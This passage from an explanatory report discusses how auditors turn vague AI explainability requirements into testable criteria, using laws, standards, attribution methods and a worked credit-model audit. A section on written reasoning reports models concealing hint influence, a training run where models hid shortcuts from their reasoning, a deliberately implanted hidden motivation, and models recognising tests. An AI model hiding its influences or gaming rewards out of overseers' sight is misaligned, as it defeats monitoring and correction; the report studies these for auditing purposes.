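- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle includes no measure of quality, so a false and unintelligible reason would satisfy it. The next two principles address quality, but they can conflict. A detailed, accurate account may be useless to a lay reader, and a short, clear one may leave out a lot. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow flexibility in measuring accuracy, and they compare this to a neuroscientist describing the same finding differently to a colleague and to a parent.

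The principle on knowledge limits has no real counterpart in Article 86 or Article 15(1)(h). Suppose a loan model rejects a farmer whose seasonal income is unlike anything in its training data. The lender might explain the refusal clearly and accurately and still not meet this principle, because the model should not have made a decision in that case.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk management framework from 2023, instead defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. NIST adds that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". In an October 2021 draft, NIST (2021) had treated explainability as whether people could easily understand a model's operations, so an auditor would have had to test people's understanding. A correct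 diagram might be enough to meet the framework's definition, read literally, although the accompanying text recommends descriptions suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

The international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, describes explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note to the definition links explainability to the question "why", which NIST assigns to interpretability. An auditor following ISO and one following NIST could therefore look for different things when checking a lender for "explainability". The ISO definition also doesn't specify which factors are important or which humans must be able to understand them. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, lists methods of explanation and the objectives they can serve for different groups, which is more useful to a company choosing a method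 than to an auditor deciding whether that method is inadequate.

### A law that makes allowance for difficulty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares policy in eight jurisdictions, describes it as a comprehensive statute. The Act provides that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Operators of "high-impact" AI must also plan how to explain the results, the main criteria and an overview of the training data, as far as is technically feasible.

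That qualification sets it apart from the GDPR. A Korean lender whose model is hard to explain can cite technical limits, and an auditor would then have to decide how hard the lender should have tried. In the EU, the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity is not an excuse.

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Explain what? | To whom? | For what purpose? | How well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
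| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's operation and output | Deployers | To interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Sufficiently", to an "appropriate" degree |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person | Only in a recital: to exercise their rights | "Clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), since the 2025 ruling | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person whose data the company used | To contest the decision | Concise and intelligible; a bare formula fails |
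| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The main criteria and principles behind the result | The affected person | Open | Clear and meaningful, as far as feasible |
| NIST's four principles | Outputs, processes or both | The intended recipient | Varies with the situation | Understandable and accurate, with no threshold |
| NIST's risk framework | The mechanisms underlying operation | Operators, overseers and users | Insight into how the system works and how far to trust it | Suited to role, knowledge and skill |
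| ISO/IEC 22989 | The important factors behind results | Humans | Open | Humans can understand it |

No row lists the auditor as the recipient. In a doctoral thesis on transparency in EU law, Söderlund distinguishes transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies. Most of these provisions concern individuals or the organisations that use a system. An auditor therefore has to judge whether an explanation would work for someone else, either by testing it with such people or by guessing.

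### One system, different verdicts

The texts answer the four questions differently, so a lender can satisfy one text and fail another with the same model. For example, a lender might publish its full scoring formula, a weighted sum of thirty factors. The formula is a representation of the model's mechanisms, which is how NIST's risk framework defines explainability. But if the lender sent a refused applicant only the formula, that explanation would probably fail under the GDPR.

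Another lender uses a neural network whose workings nobody can describe. It reruns the model for each refused applicant and truthfully writes that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments in the past year. An Austrian court could accept that letter, but the letter contains no representation of the model's mechanisms. It also doesn't help a loan officer judge when to distrust the score, which is closer to Article 13's purpose.

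The duty to explain also falls on different parties. In CK's case it fell on the company that calculated the score, but under Article 86 it would fall on the deployer, here the phone operator. The GDPR right is certain to apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 has no such condition. If a loan officer genuinely decides, using the score as one input, a letter that explains the officer's reasoning without mentioning the score might satisfy Article 86.

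The right kind of explanation also depends on its purpose. Sheh and Monteath think a service robot that has puzzled its user may do better to give an explanation the user is likely to accept than the true one. For compliance work, they insist on the true reason, and they warn that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have received. A lender that designs its letters to satisfy customers, then gives them to an auditor as proof of compliance, may have satisfied its customers without meeting the legal requirement.

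### Why the drafters leave the word open

Phillips and colleagues chose a "deliberately broad" definition of an explanation because the range of applications is so wide, and they expect developers, regulators and end users to need different things. They also say that researchers were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of explanations, so in 2021 there was little basis for setting a threshold. They present the principles as a roadmap for later measurement. NIST likewise says in its risk framework that the recommended actions are not a checklist.

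Researchers have not agreed on a definition that legislators could borrow. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition and compares four from the research literature. In one, information counts as an explanation only if it makes any representative of the target group understand the matter. In another, it need only contribute to the recipient's understanding. A refusal letter that half of applicants can follow would fail the stricter definition and might pass the looser one. The paper starts from the looser definition and argues that correctness belongs in it as well.

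Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and that the resulting liability risk will deter investment. They propose their own definitions, under which a system is explainable if its reasons make sense at least to experts in the field. This would be clearer but could still serve the wrong audience, since a lender could pass with reasons that no applicant understands.

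The drafters' reasons justify setting different tests for different readers, but not leaving out tests altogether. A regulator could set one test for letters to applicants and another for manuals used by loan officers. The measurement problem was a better excuse in 2021 than it is now, though it still partly applies to the accuracy of explanations. Prabhakar and colleagues point to another reason tests are missing, which is that a statute can create a duty and leave the details to later rules. Those details then tend to end up in voluntary guidance that carries no penalty.

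The Court of Justice got further than the drafters because it first decided who the explanation was for and what it had to do. Once it had held that the explanation must help the person contest the decision, it could rule out the formula and the step-by-step account without a theory of explanation. The recital for Article 86 gives a similar purpose, so a court could read "clear and meaningful" in the same way. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues for this reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively.

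Official guidance has so far addressed other duties. In July 2026 the Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50 and matters such as labelling AI-generated content. An auditor looking for guidance on "transparency" will find nothing in them about how well a lender must explain a refusal. The harmonised standards that could add detail to Article 13 are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

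## Which claims about explanations can be tested?

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Toronto's Vector Institute, that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability, which metrics to use or how to report the results. An auditor can still split "this system is explainable" into narrower claims that evidence could contradict.

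| Claim | How an auditor tests it | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents exist | Ask for the manual, the letters and the decision records | The lender produced them | Whether they are true |
| The explanation is faithful | Change the inputs it names and rerun the model | Those inputs affect the result as stated | Whether it leaves out something that matters more |
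| The explanation is stable | Explain near-identical cases and compare | Trivial differences don't change the reasons | Whether the reasons are right |
| Different methods agree | Run several methods on one decision | The reasons don't depend on which of them the lender chose | Whether the methods share an error |
| Readers understand or decide better | Give people like the intended readers a task | Such people can do that task | Whether what they understood is true |

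Testing the claim about documents proves the least, but the other tests depend on it. To rerun a refusal from last March, an auditor needs the model version the lender used and the applicant's data as it stood at the time. If the lender kept neither, nobody can check its explanation of that refusal.

### How software scores each input

A lender that can't describe how its model combines its inputs can use software that gives each input a score. The best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both explain one decision at a time. They can work on any model because they only need to feed it applications and record its outputs.

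Suppose a model starts each applicant at 30 points, adds one point for every €1,000 of yearly income, and subtracts 30 points if the applicant has missed more than three payments. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €25,000 and has missed eight payments gets 25 points, so the model refuses them.

LIME would explain the refusal as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application, with the inputs altered at random.
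2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give the most weight to the copies closest to the real application.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The weight on each input is its score.

If the copies have between six and ten missed payments, they all lose the same 30 points. LIME then gives weight only to income and none to missed payments. A wider range of copies would produce a different explanation, and the analyst chooses the range.

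SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

1. Start from the model's average score for a reference group of applicants.
2. Fill in the real applicant's inputs one at a time, borrowing the missing ones from the reference group, and note how far the average score moves at each step.
3. Repeat this for every order in which the inputs could be filled in.
4. Average the movements for each input.

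If the reference group earns €35,000 on average and one member in ten has missed more than three payments, the average score is 62. The applicant scores 37 points below that, and SHAP assigns 10 of those points to income and 27 to missed payments. The order in which the inputs are considered makes no difference here because the model adds the two effects. If the model deducted more for missed payments when income was low, averaging over the orders would divide the extra deduction between the two inputs. Thirty inputs have more than 10³² possible orders, so the software normally uses a sample of them or a shortcut that suits a particular kind of model.

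The lender could therefore attribute the refusal to income or to missed payments, and support either explanation with a respected tool. Neither tool has malfunctioned, because LIME measured how small changes would affect the result, while SHAP measured what put this applicant's score below the average. The applicant may care more about what would have led to approval, which the Court of Justice suggested explaining in CK's case. Here, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed three payments or fewer, or had an income of €50,000.

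### Agreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had come across disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. They then ran six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input counted for or against the result. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists who had to choose between them mostly relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

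*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a reason why explanation methods disagree. Eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler one, but they do so over different neighbourhoods (sets of changes to the input) and measure the fit differently. No method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. Asking which method is right therefore makes little sense until someone specifies which changes matter, and a legal duty to be "explainable" doesn't specify them.

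The more recent *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes making agreement part of a score for each explained decision. Half of the score reflects how much of the variation in predictions the top inputs account for, 30% the agreement between SHAP's and LIME's rankings, and 20% how consistent the explanations of similar decisions stay over time. In a case study of a fraud-detection system handling 50,000 transactions a day, 23% of decisions fell below the required threshold when auditors arrived. The share was 62% for transactions above $10,000, the riskiest category, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the higher rate there. This is one author's account of one system, and the organisation sets its own threshold.

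Pathak counts disagreement between SHAP and LIME as a failure of governance. By that test, the lender in the example fails, although anyone could work out its model's decisions by hand. Agreement isn't strong evidence either. Both LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP feed the model invented applications, some of which may be impossible, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If the model behaves strangely on these, both methods may pick up the same error.

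### Stability

LIME alters its copies at random, so it can produce different explanations of the same decision on different runs, a problem Pathak cites from earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. An applicant who asked twice might receive two sets of reasons. The lender could fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same result, but that result would still be only one of several possible explanations.

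An auditor also has to decide how much stability to expect. In the example, applicants with three and four missed payments differ by 30 points, so their explanations should differ too. A letter that always gave "overall credit profile" as the reason would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Stability is most useful for catching failures. If changing one digit of the phone number on an application changes the reasons, something is wrong with the explanations or the model.

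### Faithfulness

An auditor can test whether a letter is faithful by changing the inputs it names. In the weakest version of this test, a letter passes if the score moves. The letter about income passes, since another €1,000 adds a point, and so does the letter about missed payments. In a stricter version, the auditor replaces the named input with a typical value and checks whether the decision changes. With an income of €35,000, the applicant would have only 35 points and still be refused, but with one missed payment they would have 55 points and get the loan, so only the letter about missed payments passes.

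One version tests whether income affected the score, and the other tests whether income was the reason for the refusal. A criterion that asks for "faithful" explanations without saying which it means leaves the auditor with a term that is still vague, though narrower than the original. Even the stricter test covers only what the letter mentions. If the lender's model had forty inputs, the auditor would also need to hold the named ones fixed and vary the rest to see whether an unmentioned input could reverse the decision by itself.

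Researchers have also looked for cases where an explanation can't be faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learnt, with random ones, working backwards from the output layer. This destroys what the network has learnt, so an explanation of its decisions should change too. Some methods passed, but others, such as Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly the same picture even with the upper layers randomised, which means they were mostly showing features of the image, such as its edges.

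After the check became popular, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative maps could score well on it. They also found that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's activity in place, so even a good explanation shouldn't change completely. They concluded that the check can't rank methods. An auditor can still use it to raise doubts about a method that gives the same explanation for a trained network and a random one, but a pass is very little evidence that the method's explanation of any particular decision is right.

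A company can also make explanations look acceptable without making them faithful, so the auditor has good reason to choose the test cases. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, wherever these perform well enough, because explanations added afterwards can mislead. The auditor then doesn't have to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because the model is its own explanation.

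### What readers do with an explanation

User studies are less common than laboratory measures. Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers in 2023 and found that about one in five evaluated explanations with users. User studies also don't always measure the same thing. An explanation might help readers predict what the model will do, feel more confident in it, or make better decisions with the model's help, and it can do one of these without the others.

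*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see how it worked. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the detail overloaded them.

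That last result is awkward for Article 13 of the AI Act, which is meant to let deployers use a system's output appropriately. A software firm could show that loan officers understand its model, but the same officers might still approve loans that the model had scored very inaccurately.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding an explanation from the AI made no significant difference. Many of these experiments used short tasks and older systems, so the result may not hold for a loan officer who has used the same tool for a year.

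Experts aren't necessarily better judges of explanations than laypeople. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople put more trust in more faithful explanations, while experts trusted explanations that matched their existing beliefs. An auditor who asks experienced loan officers whether the reasons "look right" may therefore be measuring how well the reasons match the officers' own beliefs.

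A good user test would start from what the reader of an explanation needs to do. Refused applicants could receive real letters, some based on data containing an error, and the auditor could count how many applicants spot it. Loan officers could receive a mix of sound and faulty scores, and the auditor could count how many of each they override. Both tests produce numbers that somebody else can check by repeating the test. But a simple, plausible explanation that is false may do better on these tests than a complicated one that is true, so the auditor still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

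### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender that uses one to assess applications could file this text as the explanation for each decision. The text is far easier to read than a list of scores, and it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the question of whether the text describes that process accurately.

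Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused it, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint (Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When training rewarded models for using the hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

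Newer measurements are higher and more varied. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

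The result also depends heavily on who or what classifies the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to authority, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Two auditors could therefore test the same model on the same questions and report noticeably different levels of faithfulness without either making a mistake.

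Many products show users only the final answer and keep the reasoning hidden or summarised. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words linked to it:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
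| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would have missed the influence in about two-thirds of these cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a relevant word, although 93% of its reasoning did. The word search is crude. Its terms include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which might appear for unrelated reasons, and it would miss paraphrases. It also reverses one finding of the companion study. Appeals to authority had one of the lowest acknowledgment rates, 53.9%, when another language model judged the full reasoning, but the highest rate in the word search.

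In all these experiments, the researcher knows the hidden influence, an advantage that an ordinary auditor lacks. A lender's auditor could copy the method by changing one field, such as the postcode, in otherwise identical applications, then checking whether the reasoning mentions that field whenever the decision changes. This would test only the influences the auditor had thought of.

### How training can spoil the evidence

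Training can also make written reasoning less useful as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high mark without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

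Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. This was a small run, not part of any production model, but a comparison makes the cause fairly clear. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

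*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of forum posts, adds a case where the relevant test came too late. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how far models can control what appears in their reasoning. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model, so an auditor could not have discovered this from the tests available then.

Researchers mostly still defend reading a model's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this approach imperfect but promising, and warn that development decisions could destroy its usefulness. It doesn't require the reasoning to be fully faithful, because reasoning that omits some influences can still reveal many kinds of misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether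 it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An auditor might reasonably accept written reasoning as a source of warnings but not as proof of why a model refused a particular loan.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers can also look inside the model. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.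 The tools score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Nothing in this training directly rewards true descriptions, so the researchers tested their faithfulness separately. In one test, the model was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and fed the change into the model. The ending changed about half the time. This is the same kind of test as changing an applicant's missed payments and rerunning the score, but the result is far less reliable.

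Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit that tested the tool. Researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and asked an auditor to find the motivation. Without the data used to implant the motivation, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time with other tools for inspecting the model. That is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

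The tool has also described phrases that were not in the text the model was reading. A person can catch these errors by checking the text, but the tool may make similar errors about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check directly. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the tool's output and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Judging by the tool's descriptions, Claude represented the task as a test in 26% of cases on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. This affects every other test in this section, because if models behave differently when a situation resembles a test, an audit that uses obviously artificial loan applications may measure behaviour that real applicants never encounter.

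In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

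Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). If an auditor took NIST's definition of explainability to require a complete account of a model's "mechanisms", every large language model would probably fail, since two of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer treat such an account as their main goal.

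### How access limits the tests

What an auditor can test depends on the access the company gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and activations and retrain the system. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers development records, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results.

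Applied to the five claims, the differences look like this:

| Claim | Outputs only | Add the internals | Add the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents exist | Only for published ones | No change | Fully testable |
| Faithful | Change named inputs and compare results | Also randomise weights or edit activations | Also check whether training shaped the explanations |
| Stable | Testable if explanations come with outputs | Also test methods that use internals | Also compare with earlier versions |
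| Methods agree | LIME and general-purpose SHAP | Also methods that use internals | Little change |
| Readers understand or decide better | Testable with recruited readers | Little change | Also use real outcomes to see when the model was wrong |

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading companies' private models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. They argue that explanations built from outputs alone are often unreliable, and that readers need to know what access the auditor had to interpret an audit's results. Companies worry that fuller access would let their models leak. One compromise is to let auditors run any analysis on the company's own computers while preventing them from copying the weights.

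An auditor can learn a lot about a loan-scoring model with a few dozen inputs from its outputs alone. If the company doesn't limit queries, the auditor can run thousands of altered applications and find out quite precisely what changes the score. A language model accepts any text as input, so no auditor could test more than a tiny fraction of what might influence it. The model's written reasoning therefore matters more, and an auditor who receives only final answers loses most of what that reasoning could reveal.

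Training records can show whether a penalty affected a model's reasoning. The model in Google's small run would have looked more honest at the end than at the beginning to anyone who read its reasoning. An auditor with the weights could have looked for shortcuts that the reasoning left out, but only the training records would show that a penalty had affected the reasoning.

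## How does an auditor turn a vague requirement into a check?

A law that requires a "sufficiently transparent" system doesn't name any of the tests described so far. The auditor has to choose one, decide what result is good enough, and defend both choices. Professional standards describe what makes a criterion usable but leave others to write one.

### What makes a criterion suitable

The IAASB requires criteria to have five qualities. The word "explainable", used alone, has trouble with all of them:

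| Quality | What it means | "Explainable" on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the report's readers make decisions | Depends on the reader: a lender buying a model and a refused applicant face different decisions |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Nobody has said which factors matter |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Auditors can choose different tests and disagree |
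| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Depends on who picks the meaning, and why |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the results | Readers know the word but may each take it differently |

Unreliability is the easiest failure to demonstrate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, identified 41 metrics and found no universally accepted approach.

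An auditor can write a new criterion for a particular job, as long as it does not produce a misleading report and the report's readers can see it. The IAASB also considers it desirable for those readers, or the client, to acknowledge that the criterion suits their purposes. It thinks an engagement is more likely to make sense if the readers helped choose the criteria. For a credit model, that would mean asking the lenders who use it as well as the software firm that sells it.

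The IAASB leaves auditors to judge how much weight each quality deserves, and the qualities can conflict. For example, counting documents gives very consistent results but may tell a lender little. Watching loan officers use the system tells a lender more, but the results vary from one group of officers to the next.

Lam and colleagues set a stricter condition. In their "criterion audit", criteria are verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy to count as compliant. Each condition must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is obtainable during the audit. The audit then follows five steps:

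1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the law requires of it.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report showing whether the system met each criterion, along with the final outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating that outcome.

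Lam and colleagues' criteria for New York's hiring law show how much an auditor may have to add. Eight of the fourteen concern the statistical analysis of bias that the law requires. The other six concern governance and risk assessment, which the law doesn't mention. They included those six because they doubted that a company could do the analysis rigorously without them. That view is reasonable, but it means a company could comply with the law and still fail the audit.

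Even these criteria leave room for judgement. One requires the company to justify what it counts as a positive outcome for a candidate, and the auditor has to decide whether interview rates or hiring rates suit the tool better. The final opinion can be "unambiguous" even if the auditor had to use judgement to reach it.

### One credit model, three criteria

The following example and its figures are invented. A software firm sells lenders a credit model that gives loan officers a score for each applicant and the main reasons for it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the model to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" its output. The firm hires an auditor, who considers three criteria.

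**Criterion A** is that the documents exist. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists twelve items that the instructions for use must contain, from the provider's contact details to the handling of logs. The auditor asks for a document covering each item and finds all twelve.

**Criterion B** requires the stated reasons to match the model's behaviour. The auditor picks 500 past cases at random, changes the inputs named in the reasons and checks whether the score responds as stated. The reasons match in 410 cases, or 82%.

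**Criterion C: loan officers can predict the effect of a change.** Each of 40 loan officers sees one case with its reasons, then says whether a particular change, such as two fewer missed payments, would reverse the model's recommendation. Twenty-six of them (65%) answer correctly.

The results for B and C come from samples, so the auditor has to allow for chance. If a share *p* of *n* cases pass, a common approximation puts the true share within this range, with 95% confidence:

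*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the 500 cases, this gives 82% plus or minus 3.4 points, or about 79% to 85%. For the 40 officers, it gives 65% plus or minus 14.8 points, or about 50% to 80%.

Article 13 doesn't set a pass mark, so the auditor also has to choose one:

| Criterion | Result | Pass mark of 80% | Pass mark of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: documents exist | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| B: reasons match | 82% (79–85%) | Pass on the sample, unproven for all cases | Fail |
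| C: officers predict changes | 65% (50–80%) | Fail | Fail |

The same model therefore fails at either mark if the auditor follows Lam and colleagues and requires it to meet all three conditions, but passes at both if the auditor uses only the document check.

If criterion B sets an 80% mark, it has to specify whether the mark applies to the sample or to every case the model scores. The firm passes if it applies to the sample, because 410 matches in 500 cases is 82%. It doesn't pass if the mark applies to every case, because a true rate of exactly 80% would still produce 410 or more matches in about one sample in seven. To be confident that the rate across all cases is above 80%, the auditor would need about 417 matches in the 500 cases, or the same 82% in a sample of about 1,420.

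Choosing between 80% and 90% means deciding how many bad explanations to tolerate. If lenders score 10,000 applicants a year, an 80% pass mark allows up to 2,000 cases where the reasons given don't match the model, and a 90% mark allows up to 1,000. The auditor could look for evidence that favours one mark, such as data on whether loan officers who see reasons that are right 82% of the time make better decisions than those who see none. Without such evidence, the choice of mark is only a convention.

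An honest report on each criterion would be narrow:

- **Documents.** The firm holds a document for each of the twelve entries. The auditor did not test whether the documents are correct or whether loan officers understand them.
- **Matching reasons.** The reasons matched the model's behaviour in 410 of 500 sampled cases, using a test that the report describes. The sample does not establish that the overall rate is at least 80%, and it indicates a rate below 90%.
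- **Prediction.** Of 40 loan officers, 26 correctly predicted the effect of one change to an application. This is below 80%, though the small sample leaves the true rate uncertain.

None of these reports concludes that the system is "sufficiently transparent", because test results can't show that the chosen criterion is what the phrase means.

The firm might ask to change the criterion after seeing the results. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor may agree to change the terms of the job only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence already gathered. An auditor who had found 82% on the matching test couldn't switch to counting documents and ignore that result. But nothing similar protects readers if the firm and auditor agree to count documents from the start.

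### An exact number can measure the wrong thing

The document check produced the most exact result in the example, but that result is the least informative about whether a loan officer can interpret a score. In social science terms, transparency is a *construct*, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this idea to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*, which distinguishes *construct reliability*, whether similar inputs give similar results, from *construct validity*, whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to.

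Their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to give extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs, and many used models that treated future costs, which are easy to count, as a stand-in for needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra support were Black. Even a perfect prediction of costs would have led to the wrong selection.

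Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree, which no one can settle with a yes or no. Several of these aspects suggest checks that the auditor of the credit model could make:

- **Content validity** is whether a measure covers the whole construct. Article 13 wants deployers to interpret the output *and* use it appropriately. Counting documents covers neither directly, and the prediction test covers only the first.
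- **Discriminant validity** is whether a measure has picked up something else. Experienced officers might predict the model's behaviour from their general knowledge of lending. The auditor could give the same task to officers who don't see the reasons. If they scored 60%, the reasons would have added very little to the 65%.
- **Convergent validity** is whether a measure agrees with others of the same thing. The three criteria gave 100%, 82% and 65%, so they can't all be good measures of transparency.
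- **Predictive validity** is whether a measure predicts related outcomes that it doesn't include. A good transparency score should go with officers catching more of the model's mistakes. The apartment-pricing experiments described earlier give reason for doubt, because people who understood a model better were worse at noticing its large errors.
- **Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the measure. School districts that judged teachers by changes in pupils' test scores encouraged them to teach to the test. A firm that auditors judge by its documents will probably write better documents.

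Another weakness of the prediction test is that guessing could produce its result. If the officers had only two possible answers and guessed, they would get about half right, and a group of 40 would get 26 or more right about one time in 25. The result is weak evidence that the officers understand the model at all. The test is closest to what the law requires, but it needs many more officers before anyone should rely on it.

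### What counts as a match

The matching test examines the model itself and yields a percentage that another auditor can check, but the auditor has to decide what counts as a match, and that choice can reverse the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests of faithfulness sometimes rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

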